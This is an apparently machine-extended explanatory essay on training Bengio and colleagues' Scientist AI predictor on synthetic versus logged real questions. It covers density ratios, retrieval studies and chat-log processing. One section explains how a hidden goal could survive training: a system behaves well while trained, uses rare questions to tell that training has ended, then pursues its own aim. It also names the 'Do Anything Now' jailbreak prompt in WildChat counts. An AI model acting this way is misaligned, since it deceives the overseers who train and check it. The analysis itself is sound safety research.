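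Proposition 4.14 states that the predictor has this property, and the proof is short. Every failure involves an answer off by more than ρ/2, which is 0.05 in the example. Under Assumption 4.13, δ eventually falls below 0.05, and from then on the share of answers off by that much goes to zero. So the proposition applies the assumption to one type of mistake and provides no separate reason to expect the predictor to be accurate on deployed questions.

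The paper also defines a version for a fixed amount of training, which allows failures on at most a share ε of deployed questions. If ε is one in a thousand, a predictor could be confidently wrong on every question about the unusual liver disease and still meet this condition. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in Remark 4.15 that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some questions that rarely come up. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory failing when an experiment reaches untested conditions. For safety-critical uses, they advise being conservative, for example by using wide confidence intervals.

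An operator can account for the predictor's error by leaving a margin. If the predictor's answers are usually within 0.03 of the posterior, and the operator wants to allow only actions with a posterior risk of harm below 0.10, the operator should require an answer below 0.07. This works whenever the error is less than 0.03. But a margin measured on common questions may be much too small for rare ones, where the operator has the least data to check it.

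According to Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal, the posterior accounts for every plausible reading of a safety rule, so the system can reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. A network that approximates the posterior provides this protection only where the approximation is good. On a rare question, it could answer with a confidence that neither the data nor the prior supports.

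### Does a unique optimum leave room for hidden goals?

The same gap affects a claim about safety. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the aim as a highly intelligent system that is "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". Requirement 3.34 seems to support a simple argument that training will produce such a system. The posterior follows from the prior and the data, so it doesn't favour any outcome of its own predictions. If the posterior is the only predictor with zero loss, a predictor that distorts its answers to serve a goal must have a higher loss, so training should remove the distortion.

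The argument holds for a predictor with exactly zero loss. While the loss is above zero, it matters how much the distortion adds to it, which depends on q. Suppose a predictor is accurate except that it underestimates the harm in one kind of question, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of its training questions. This distortion adds at most 0.00001 to the training error. If the total error is 0.001, the distortion could account for up to 1% of it, and you couldn't tell it apart from ordinary mistakes by looking at the total.

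After finite training, only generalisation constrains the answers to questions with very little weight. The same network parameters produce every answer, so training on common questions also affects the answers to rare ones. This often helps, because a network that has learned how a positive test changes the probability of one disease has probably learned something about other diseases. But it can also cause errors. Dasgupta's simulated network, trained on only one proportion of blue to green taxis, did not adjust its answers when the proportion changed.

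*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes how a hidden goal could survive training. In its example, training rewards a system for going to A, but the system has acquired the goal of reaching B in as many rounds as possible. If it goes to B during training, training changes it to go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A until training ends and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. A system that planned ahead would therefore behave well in training and pursue its own goal later.

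To do this, the system has to be able to tell training from use. The predictor in the 2026 paper keeps no memory between questions, which removes some clues, but the question itself can still be one. The density ratio measures the strength of this evidence. If a kind of question is 100 times as common in use as in training, then in an equal mixture of training and deployed questions, 100 out of every 101 questions of that kind come from users. The questions that training checks least, relative to how often users ask them, are therefore also the best evidence that training is over. This shows that such a strategy is possible, but gives no reason to think that a predictor would acquire a goal.

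Something like a goal might also arise without any planning. In response to Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal, a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that any mismatch between a system's world model and reality could produce the equivalent of persistent goals. For example, if a predictor consistently underestimated the harm from one company's products, its answers would favour that company even if nothing in the network represented that aim.

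### The reply from sparsity

The main safety result in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper applies at every stage of training, including when the loss is well above zero, so their argument doesn't depend only on the unique optimum. The result covers harmful patterns whether they come from a hidden goal or from ordinary error, but only for harms that require many wrong safety judgments or very large errors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with its safety checks in place, would raise the odds of a chosen harmful event by more than a set amount compared with giving no predictions.

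Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into narrow bands of similar loss and ask what share of each band is dangerous when the network's parameters are still random. They expect this share to be tiny, because a predictor can be wrong by a given amount in many ways, and very few of them form the pattern that a particular harmful plan requires. In his keynote talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also argues that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

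Training could still raise the share of dangerous predictors within a band. Bengio and colleagues require that it do so by no more than a fixed factor, the enrichment. Their reason for expecting a small factor is that the training process never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so no signal leads towards the dangerous ones. The result is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ enrichment × largest initial share

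If at most one in a trillion predictors in any band is dangerous at the start, and training raises that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. This follows because a limit that holds in every band also holds for the average over the bands. The hard part is showing that the starting fraction and the factor by which training raises it are both small.

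Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 harmful replies to each, so the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

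The result depends heavily on whether the mistakes are independent. They may not be, because one network produces all 10,000 judgments and the replies would probably have a lot in common. If a single faulty generalisation, such as treating any warm and supportive tone as safe, caused all the mistakes together, the share would be 1%. The strength of the argument depends on where the real figure lies between these extremes, and nobody has measured it.

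Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the mistakes that make them dangerous lie along "flat" directions, meaning changes to the predictor that hardly affect its loss. Making the predictor wrong on a question with very little weight in q is one such change. If the judgments that a harmful plan depends on are all rare in training, predictors that get them wrong can have almost the same loss as predictors that get them right. The paper partly addresses this by requiring that questions about harm make up a minimum share of training.

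Bengio and colleagues point out that a network whose answers at the start of training are all close to 0.5 is biased away from very low estimates of harm. This may provide some protection, but the protection might not last. If nearly all the training questions about harm have answers close to zero, the network could learn to give low estimates to unfamiliar questions about harm as well.

Bengio and colleagues propose testing the sparsity claim by training many networks from different random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it, because it might have missed them. They also concede that neither the initial share nor the enrichment can be computed directly in practice.

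Even a successful test would tell a doctor little about whether the predictor is right about an unusual case. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, states that the argument is about predictors that develop hidden goals and does not cover one-off honest mistakes. A confident wrong answer about a rare liver disease doesn't require coordination with any other answer, so the rarity of coordinated errors doesn't make it less likely.

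## How do synthetic questions differ from the questions people ask?

The density ratio depends on two question mixes, and before release, developers know only the one they wrote. Several research teams have compared generated questions with real ones. Most studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from the results. They used the questions to test finished systems rather than train them, so their results are good evidence of how the questions differ but weaker evidence of how those differences would affect a predictor.

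### A university assistant in Warsaw

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared two sets of questions for a chatbot that helps students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook, on its default settings, generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. To get real questions, the researchers surveyed enrolled students about what they had recently needed to know, and kept 322 questions from 89 people after removing duplicates.

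The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. A typical generated question is about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote "Session end date?" or "Timetable?". If you draw one question from each set at random, the generated one is longer at least nine times in ten.

The topics differed as well. If a developer had used the generated questions for training, the density ratios for four of the topics would have been:

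| Topic | Share of generated questions (q) | Share of student questions (λ) | Density ratio (λ / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 8.3% | 27.0% | 3.3 |
| Academic calendar | 0% | 7.5% | no limit |
| Internships | 9.7% | 2.2% | 0.23 |
| Thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% | 0.19 |

The ratios for the rarer topics are rough, since 1.2% of the student questions is only four. The generator spread its questions over 165 pages and documents. The student questions that a page could answer needed only 53, and the academic calendar alone answered a quarter of those questions.

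For 157 of the student questions, or 49%, the researchers found no single page that contained the answer. Some of these questions depended on the student's own circumstances or on live information, and others were too vague to match to a page. Every generated question had an answer in the documents, because the generator had started from them.

### Measuring the distance between two sets

Kucia and Gawlik summarise the difference in topics with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With m for the average of q and λ on each topic, it is

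JS = ½ Σ q × log₂(q / m) + ½ Σ λ × log₂(λ / m)

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two sets, draws a question from it at random and tells you only its topic. The divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the topic gives you about which set the question came from. It is 0 if the two sets have the same mix of topics and 1 if they have no topics in common.

The divergence between the Warsaw sets is 0.203 bits. A set of medical questions split evenly between jaundice and fatigue differs by about as much, 0.205 bits, from a set with 95% on jaundice and 5% on fatigue. Someone told only the topic of a question from one of these two medical sets could correctly guess which set it came from 72.5% of the time.

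A divergence is a useful summary, but it can hide the differences that matter most for accuracy in use. The density ratio for questions about the academic calendar has no limit, so a low training error would guarantee nothing about the predictor's accuracy on them. Yet these questions add only 0.0375 bits to the divergence, half their share of the student questions. A developer who wants to know where the predictor might fail has to check the ratio for each topic. The divergence also depends on how finely the topics are divided, and it doesn't reflect how people word their questions.

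The generated and student sets differ greatly in size, so Kucia and Gawlik checked whether this explained the gap between them. They drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions and compared each with the full generated set. The average divergence was 0.016 bits, less than a tenth of the gap between the generated and student sets. A sample of 165 already covered 93% of the generator's topics, and generating more questions mostly added more pages. This is expected, because a larger sample reflects the generator's own mix more exactly, and that mix didn't match the students' questions.

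### Why the generated questions favoured a slower search

The researchers tested three ways of searching the documents. Two used dense search, each in a different database. Dense search turns the question and the documents into lists of numbers and looks for similar lists. The third combined dense search with keyword matching. The researchers measured Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right page is among the first five results.

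| Search method | Generated questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB database | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant database | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant database | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

A developer with only the generated questions would choose the hybrid, which takes eight times as long as the fastest method but did no better on the student questions. A long question written from a page repeats many of the page's words, so keyword matching easily finds the page. With a question like "Timetable?", keyword matching has only one word to use.

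Kucia and Gawlik describe this as a reversal of the ranking, which is too strong, because the difference between 0.545 and 0.527 is three questions out of 165. The data support the weaker claim that a clear advantage on generated questions disappeared on real ones.

The drop in success remained when the researchers compared questions on the same topic, so the change in topics was not the only cause. The drop appeared in six of the seven largest topics that both sets covered. The exception was the class schedule, where students' broad keywords matched the main schedule page well and the generated questions were needlessly complicated.

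Even the 0.545 scored by the best of the three search methods may overstate how well it searches. Students asked for the same few pages so often that a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would also score 0.545. On the generated questions, that program would score 0.233.

The study covers one faculty and one generator on its default settings. The student questions come from a survey rather than chatbot logs, and Kucia and Gawlik suspect that people write more briefly in a survey than to a chatbot. The statistical tests treat the 322 questions as independent, although respondents supplied between three and four each on average.

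### Matching the length is not enough

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, came close to testing whether shorter synthetic questions would fix the problem. They used 1,000 real queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles, and three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from the articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, then rewrote each of these queries as a few keywords for the second set and as a natural question for the third.

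They used the queries to compare two ways of searching. One always uses a language model to write an imaginary answer, then looks for articles similar to it. The other, a cascade, starts with an ordinary hybrid search and uses a language model only if that finds nothing. A separate model scored the final answers from 1 to 5, and a query for which the search found nothing got a 1.

| | Logged queries | Generated, unedited | Generated, as keywords | Generated, as natural questions |
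|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single-word queries | 8.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Score of the cascade | 4.084 | 4.559 | 4.471 | 4.620 |
| Score with an imaginary answer every time | 3.944 | 4.607 | 4.610 | 4.610 |

The keyword set is closest to the logged queries in length but gives the most misleading result. The imaginary-answer method wins by 0.139 on the keyword set, while the cascade wins by 0.140 on logged queries. The natural questions look much less like real queries but rank the two methods correctly, with a margin of only 0.010. Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to whether the words in the query match the words in the encyclopedia. A user's query such as "human anatomy" nearly names the article, unlike five keywords that a model condenses from a complicated question about French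 painting.

Adding keyword matching to dense search raised the share of logged Danish queries for which the system found an article from 62.6% to 72.2%, but it did not improve results for the students in Warsaw, even though both groups wrote short queries. This is probably because encyclopedia users tend to type the name of a topic that has its own article, whereas a word like "timetable" could appear on many faculty pages.

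The Danish study's main claim compares two figures that measure different things. Hussain and Nielbo report that synthetic queries made a language model seem necessary for over 90% of searches, when only 27.8% of real queries needed one. The 27.8% is the share of logged queries for which the hybrid search found nothing, while the figure above 90% appears to reflect how often the methods that use a language model found something on the synthetic sets. On a common measure, the hybrid search found articles for between 623 and 794 of the 1,000 queries in each set, so it found nothing for between 21% and 38%, and the logged queries fall in the middle of that range. The change in which method performs best is firmer evidence that the synthetic queries were misleading.

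### When synthetic questions rank systems correctly

Researchers often judge a set of synthetic questions by whether it ranks systems in the same order as real questions do. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) applies this test to queries in which people describe something whose name they have forgotten. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that the two sets rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

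*Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) found that the search engines in a large competition ranked similarly on real and synthetic queries. The τ between the two rankings was 0.85, so about 92% of pairs of systems came out in the same order. The synthetic queries came from GPT-4 and from T5, an older and smaller language model.

Professional assessors had filtered both kinds of query before the test, however, keeping only 35% of the real queries, 37% of those from GPT-4 and 27% of those from T5. They discarded the rest as unreasonable or as having too few or too many relevant results. An earlier filter had also limited the real queries to the 10 to 20% of English Bing searches that looked answerable with a short passage. This filtering removes many of the vague and unanswerable questions that made the Warsaw students' questions so different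 from the generator's. The final test had 51 real and 31 synthetic queries.

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, reanalysed the same 82 queries and found that synthetic data distorted the systems' scores more than their ranking. They estimated that, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a query written by GPT-4 raised the average score by about 0.06, while having GPT-4 judge the results instead of a person raised it by about 0.21. This suggests that when a model generates training data for a predictor, its errors in the reference answers could do more damage than its errors in the questions.

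The two teams, which share several members, disagree on whether queries from GPT-4 favour systems built on GPT models. Craswell and colleagues saw no clear evidence that they do, while Rahmani and colleagues describe a systematic bias. But their regression tests for favouritism only when GPT-4 is the judge, and GPT-4 wrote only 18 queries, so the data can't show which team is right.

Whether synthetic questions rank systems in the same order as real ones also depends on how the systems differ. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) used four collections of documents, each with about 100 human questions and 100 from GPT-4o. They first compared four search settings, which differed in details such as whether the system read one passage or ten. The rankings from real and synthetic questions mostly agreed, with an average τ between 0.67 and 0.84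 on three measures of how closely the answers matched the reference answers. When they kept the search settings fixed and compared five language models, the agreement was poor, and on some measures the order was partly reversed. With so few systems, one swapped pair changes τ a good deal, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance.

The synthetic questions were generally more specific than the real ones. One generated question asks which award a particular actor won at a particular film festival, while a human question in the same collection asks how many state parks Virginia has, and the answer depends on the year. A single passage was usually enough to answer a synthetic question, but often not a human one. Language models may also differ in style, which would make their scores sensitive to how specific or open a question is, and GPT-4o's questions may suit GPT-4o.

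These studies suggest that synthetic questions rank systems well when one system is better at nearly everything, for instance because it reads more of the relevant text. The rankings are unreliable when the systems handle wording differently, as with keyword matching or query rewriting, or when they perform similarly. Even a correct ranking is a poor guide to how accurate the top system will be on real questions. Systems scored higher on synthetic questions than on real ones in Warsaw, in Denmark and in van Elburg and colleagues' four collections.

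### What patients leave out and take for granted

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes medical questions that are clear but whose right answer depends on a fact about the patient that the patient hasn't mentioned. For example, whether a drug is safe may depend on whether the person is pregnant. Such questions are easy to miss when reading through a log because nothing in the wording looks wrong.

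*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) gathered about 11,000 real health conversations from two public sets of chatbot logs. People often gave important details late, if at all. One person asked how to lower a lab result and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and untreatable. Standard medical benchmarks for language models usually provide all the relevant facts at the start.

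Paruchuri and colleagues cite a large user study by Bean and colleagues (2025), which found that a model's score on such tests does not account for the failures that appear when people use it. These failures may happen because people leave out a symptom, the model responds badly to a complete description, or people ignore good advice. Only the first cause is a difference between the questions, so better training questions would not necessarily prevent all of the failures.

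People also build assumptions into their questions. About 23% of the messages asking about treatment contained a leading question, such as whether a certain drug will work for a condition, instead of what would work best. Many of these are harmless. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 of them. One judged 26 to concern an inappropriate treatment and the other 28, and they agreed on 18. If that sample is typical, counting only those 18 implies that roughly one treatment message in twenty suggests an unsuitable treatment. The estimate is uncertain because the clinicians often disagreed and a language model did most of the sorting. The conversations are also all in English.

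Generators can write questions with false premises when instructed to. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) gives a model a common misconception about cancer and tells it to write patient questions that rely on the misconception without stating it. This produces examples of such questions but doesn't show how often patients ask them. The instructions also ask for false assumptions that are likely to mislead a language model, so the questions are deliberately harder than an ordinary sample of patients' mistakes.

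### Which differences matter for a predictor

These studies identify five ways in which synthetic questions can differ from real ones: topic, wording, unanswerability, missing context and false premises. None of them trained a system on one set of questions and tested it on the other, and a predictor doesn't search for documents, so we can't use the drop in Hit@5 to estimate how much accuracy a predictor would lose. We can still work out how each difference would affect a system that returns probabilities.

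A difference in topic carries over most directly, because it is a difference between q and λ. The effect may still be small if the network is large and can learn what it needs from similar topics.

Wording should matter less for a predictor than it does in search. Two statements with the same meaning have the same posterior, so developers can rephrase a training question and check that the network's answer stays the same, without knowing the right answer. A question like "Timetable?" is a harder problem because it isn't a statement. A person or program has to turn it into a pair (x, y) before the predictor can use it, and may misread what the asker wanted. A generator that writes finished pairs skips this step, so training on its questions doesn't show how often the step goes wrong.

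When the data don't include the date the exam session ends, a search system should decline to answer a question about it, but a predictor can still give a probability to each possible date. If a model writes the training statements from documents, nearly all of them can be settled from those documents, so the predictor gets little practice with questions where the best answer is 0.3 or 0.6 and may learn to be too confident.

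The share of true statements in the training questions can also bias the network. If 90% of a generator's statements are true, the network does best in training by answering 0.9 whenever a question contains no clue to its answer, whatever the posterior is. A simulation avoids this if its world model has the right frequencies, because it produces true and false statements in the proportions the model implies.

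Missing context is more serious because it can change the right answer. At the clinic described earlier, the probability of hepatitis given jaundice is 0.34. It rises to 0.90 if the test is also positive and falls to 0.05 if the test is negative. A program that always states both findings never trains the network on jaundice alone. Hiding some findings at random easily fixes this, and the network will then learn to answer 0.34.

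But doctors don't leave things out at random. Suppose they always run the test and mention the result only when it is positive. Every question that mentions jaundice alone then concerns a patient with a negative test, and only 5% of those patients have hepatitis. The network's answer of 0.34 is correct given jaundice alone, but it is far too high for these patients. Weighting the training questions by their density ratio can't correct this, because it assumes that the same question has the same right answer in training and in use. The 2026 Scientist AI design might handle it by recording the doctor's message as a communication act. The context would then state that the doctor mentioned jaundice and no test result, and the predictor could take the omission into account. To learn how, it would need examples of what doctors do and don't mention, which a simulation of patients alone doesn't provide.

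False premises raise a similar problem. Suppose a patient believes that a herb cures hepatitis and asks how likely they are to recover within a month if they take it. Suppose also that 90% of patients would recover if the belief were true and 30% if it were false, and that the belief has a probability of 0.01 given the data. If the context presents the belief as a fact, the correct answer is 0.90. If the context presents it as the patient's claim, and the claim is no evidence about the herb, the correct answer is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.30, or about 0.31. Each answer is correct for its context, but only 0.31 is safe to give the patient. A developer who generates contexts only from true statements would never train the predictor on the second kind of context, which is the one patients need.

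## How can logs of real queries be turned into training questions?

A log contains the vague, incomplete and mistaken questions that generators tend to leave out, and it shows how often people ask them. But few logged messages come with a reliable answer, so developers have to process them into pairs (x, y) before a predictor can train on them. Several of the usual processing steps distort the mix of questions that made the log useful.

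### One message, step by step

Suppose the clinic's doctors use a chat assistant. One writes that Maria Lopez, 42, has yellow eyes, adds that her blood test is positive, and then asks, "so is it hepatitis then?"

| Step | What happens to the message |
|---|---|
| Collect with consent | The clinic keeps the conversation because doctor and patient have both agreed |
| Remove personal data | "Maria Lopez, 42" becomes "a patient in her forties" |
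| Restore missing context | "Does this patient, who has yellow eyes and a positive blood test, have hepatitis?" |
| Merge duplicates | The message joins 699 others that ask the same thing |
| Group by type | Diagnosis of liver disease |
| Sample | A program draws it for training, along with other logged questions |
| Rewrite as a pair | x is "the patient has jaundice and a positive blood test", y is "the patient has hepatitis" |
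| Obtain a reference answer | 1 if later tests confirm hepatitis, 0 if they rule it out |

Researchers got users' permission for two large public logs in different ways. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to data collection and then confirmed in a second window that the researchers could publish their conversations. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) relied on the terms of use of a website where visitors could chat with 25 language models.

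Zhao and colleagues used software to find and delete personal details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove every conversation that contained such details. Removing whole conversations can change the mix of topics. Suppose 10% of conversations are medical, and personal details appear in half of those and in 5% of the rest. Removing all the affected conversations cuts the medical share from 10% to about 5.5%.

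The doctor's last message makes sense only with the two before it. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one user message, so a developer who takes each message separately will often lose context. Including the whole conversation can also be wrong, because people change the subject. One WildChat user asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then asked for code for a web page that splits a bill.

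A language model can write out the full question, but it should add only details from the conversation. If the doctor never mentioned a test, the model shouldn't invent a result for it.

### How merging duplicates discards the frequencies

Developers have good reason to merge duplicate questions, since a network may memorise a question it sees hundreds of times, and a test that repeats training questions is too easy. But if they keep one copy of each question and sample the copies evenly, they lose the record of how often people asked each one. The table shows the effect on a log of 1,000 messages containing three different questions.

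| Question | Times logged | Share of log (λ) | Share after merging (q) | Density ratio (λ / q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis, given jaundice and a positive test | 700 | 70% | 33.3% | 2.1 |
| Hepatitis, given jaundice alone | 290 | 29% | 33.3% | 0.87 |
| An unusual liver disease | 10 | 1% | 33.3% | 0.03 |

The result is the same as if someone had written the three questions without looking at the log. Developers can avoid this by storing the count with each merged question and sampling in proportion to it.

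Anyone estimating λ from logs also has to decide what to count. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical messages that someone may have submitted in bulk with a script. They left removing duplicates to later work and warned that their topic shares might not reflect real-world use. In WildChat, one prompt designed to get explicit stories out of the chatbot appears 3,903 times from 211 users, while another, called "Do Anything Now", appears 2,337 times from 531 users. Which prompt is more common depends on whether one counts messages or users. If a doctor asks the same thing every day, the estimate should count it every time, but messages that a script once sent in bulk to a demonstration site are poor evidence of what a clinic will ask.

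### Grouping, sampling and rewriting

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to group conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, and an algorithm groups similar summaries. A model then names the groups and arranges them under broader headings. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. It may be less accurate on vague real messages.

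The shares also depend on who defines the categories. Zhao and colleagues classified 6.7% of a sample of English WildChat conversations as coding, while Tamkin and colleagues put coding at 15 to 25% in each of the logs they compared, including WildChat. Zhao and colleagues looked only at the first message of each conversation, which may explain part of the gap. A developer who used Tamkin and colleagues' classification would give coding two to four times the share of training questions that Zhao and colleagues' would suggest.

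Filters can easily remove the vague messages that make a log valuable. Before analysing topics, Zheng and colleagues dropped messages shorter than 32 characters, a rule that would exclude "so is it hepatitis then?", which has 24. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts with 1,039,785 WildChat conversations and keeps the 478,498 in English. It then excludes immediate refusals and anything that WildChat's labels mark as adversarial, explicit or too ambiguous to classify, and draws 100,000 at random from the rest. These filters suit a study of how conversations go wrong, but the random sample lacks the ambiguous messages they removed.

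Many messages can't be rewritten as pairs, because most people who write to a chatbot aren't asking whether something is true. In Zhao and colleagues' sample, 62% of conversations began with a request for help with writing, and about 12% with a request for facts or mathematics. The other requests could still help train a predictor that checks other AI systems, one of the proposed uses of the Scientist AI. For example, if a user asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord, x can be the request and the chatbot's draft, and y can be "sending this letter will harm the user".

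### When logged questions have no answers

The simplest way to get a reference answer is to wait for the outcome. The clinic can wait for further tests, and a question about next month's rain has an answer once the month is over. But waiting takes too long for questions about distant events, and some outcomes never reach the log. Suppose every patient with hepatitis comes back for more tests, but only half of the others do. Among patients with jaundice and a positive test, the clinic then has outcomes for 900 with hepatitis and 49 without. The network learns to answer 0.95, although the right answer is 0.90.

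Experts can answer sooner, but 10,000 questions at five minutes each would take them more than 800 hours. They also disagree with each other, as the two clinicians did in Paruchuri and colleagues' study of health conversations.

The log also contains the old chatbot's replies, but these may be poor answers to copy. Zheng and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 2, on two parts of their log. After training on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it scored 47.7% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, up from 42.4%. When trained instead on 39,000 conversations in which users had voted for the replies of weaker, openly available models, it scored 45.0%. They attribute the smaller gain to the quality of the answers, though the questions differed too, and the log may contain some of the exam questions. They suggest keeping the users' messages and having a better model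 write new replies. A predictor trained on those replies would learn to reproduce the better model's answers, which may differ from the posterior.

### Training without any answers

Developers can also train on real questions without obtaining any answers, by using a self-consistency loss, which builds on the consistency checks described earlier. The method applies to a posterior network, which takes data x and returns probabilities for something unknown, θ. Here x is the patient's two findings and θ is whether the patient has hepatitis. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

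p(x) = p(θ) × p(x | θ) / p(θ | x)

The left side is the proportion of all patients who have both findings. It doesn't depend on whether this patient has hepatitis, so the right side must be the same for both values of θ. Of every 100,000 patients at the clinic, 900 have both findings and hepatitis, and 98 have both findings without hepatitis, so the numerator is 0.009 or 0.00098.

| Network's answer | Right side, with hepatitis | Right side, without hepatitis |
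|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.009 / 0.60 = 0.015 | 0.00098 / 0.40 = 0.002 |
| 0.90 | 0.009 / 0.90 = 0.010 | 0.00098 / 0.10 = 0.010 |

The mismatch in the first row shows that 0.60 is wrong. The loss is the variance of the logarithm of the right side, with θ drawn from the network's current answer. It is about 0.79 for an answer of 0.60 and zero for the exact posterior.

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, combine this self-consistency loss with ordinary training on simulations. They prove that if the prior p(θ) and the likelihood p(x | θ) are known, the target of the combined loss is still the exact posterior, whatever real data the developer adds. In that case, the developer can add logged questions to the training data without changing the target.

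In one test, a network trained on 1,024 simulated examples became far too confident on data well outside the simulated range. Adding as few as four examples resembling real data, without answers, clearly improved the network.

Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, applied the method to the harder problem of judging how well competing statistical models explain a dataset. They compared four designs:

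- a posterior network with an exact formula for the likelihood
- a posterior network with a second network that estimates the likelihood
- a network that directly estimates how probable the data are under each model
- a network that directly estimates how probable each model is given the data

Two case studies used artificial data. A third used the reaction times of 17 people deciding whether strings of letters were words, and the fourth used the numbers of air passengers travelling from 15 European countries to the United States. For the real data, the researchers compared the networks with a slow but very accurate method.

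With an exact likelihood, self-consistency training worked well. Ordinary training gave estimates for the 17 people that were far from the accurate ones. Adding self-consistency training on all 17 people's data made the estimates almost perfect, and using only 10 people's data left slightly larger errors for the other seven. With the passenger data, training on eight countries mainly improved the estimates for those eight, but it also helped somewhat with the other seven. On artificial data far from anything in training, self-consistency training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

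The results were much worse without an exact likelihood. When a second network estimated it, self-consistency training didn't improve the reaction-time estimates and left large errors in the passenger estimates. The two direct designs didn't compare models accurately on artificial data outside the simulated range, with or without self-consistency training. On the reaction-time problem, these designs did no better than chance even on simulated data, so the researchers dropped them.

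The gains were largest on the data included in training, which supports training on the questions people actually ask. However, a general predictor would often lack an exact likelihood. A causal model might supply one for jaundice, but nobody can write down how probable a particular newspaper article would be if a political claim were true. The predictor would have to estimate that probability too, and two wrong estimates can agree. Suppose one network always answers 0.02 for hepatitis and another treats every finding as equally common in all patients. Together they would pass the check perfectly, a problem Mishra and colleagues describe in general terms, but they would not help the doctor tell which patients have hepatitis.

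*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) extends self-consistency training to real data that arrive over time, as new messages in a log do. Its experiments all used statistical models with well-defined variables, so it is unclear how well the method would work on questions in ordinary language.

### Whose questions the logs contain

Developers without users of their own can use the two public logs. Companies with popular chatbots have much larger private logs and sometimes publish studies of them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

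| Log | Who asked | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Zhao and colleagues) | Visitors to a free chatbot, April 2023 to May 2024 | People who refused publication |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues) | Visitors to a site for trying out and comparing models, April to August 2023 | Conversations with personal details |
| Claude.ai sample (Tamkin and colleagues) | Users of the free and Pro versions | Business customers |
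| ChatGPT sample (Williams and colleagues) | Users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, August 2025 to March 2026 | Temporary chats, staff, business and programming services, conversations with attached files |

Zhao and colleagues warn that their chatbot's users probably came largely from the technology world, because it was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Links on Reddit brought in particular communities, and anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site with accounts. At least one of two automatic filters flagged about 10% of user messages as toxic. *WildVis* (2024) shows that WildChat also has a large cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

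LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. Someone testing a chatbot may ask a riddle they already know the answer to, unlike a doctor who asks because they don't know.

A newer log isn't necessarily better. An expanded version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the data from before September 2024, because the later data contains huge spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic. It also treats results about individual users with caution, since the log identifies users only by a scrambled IP address.

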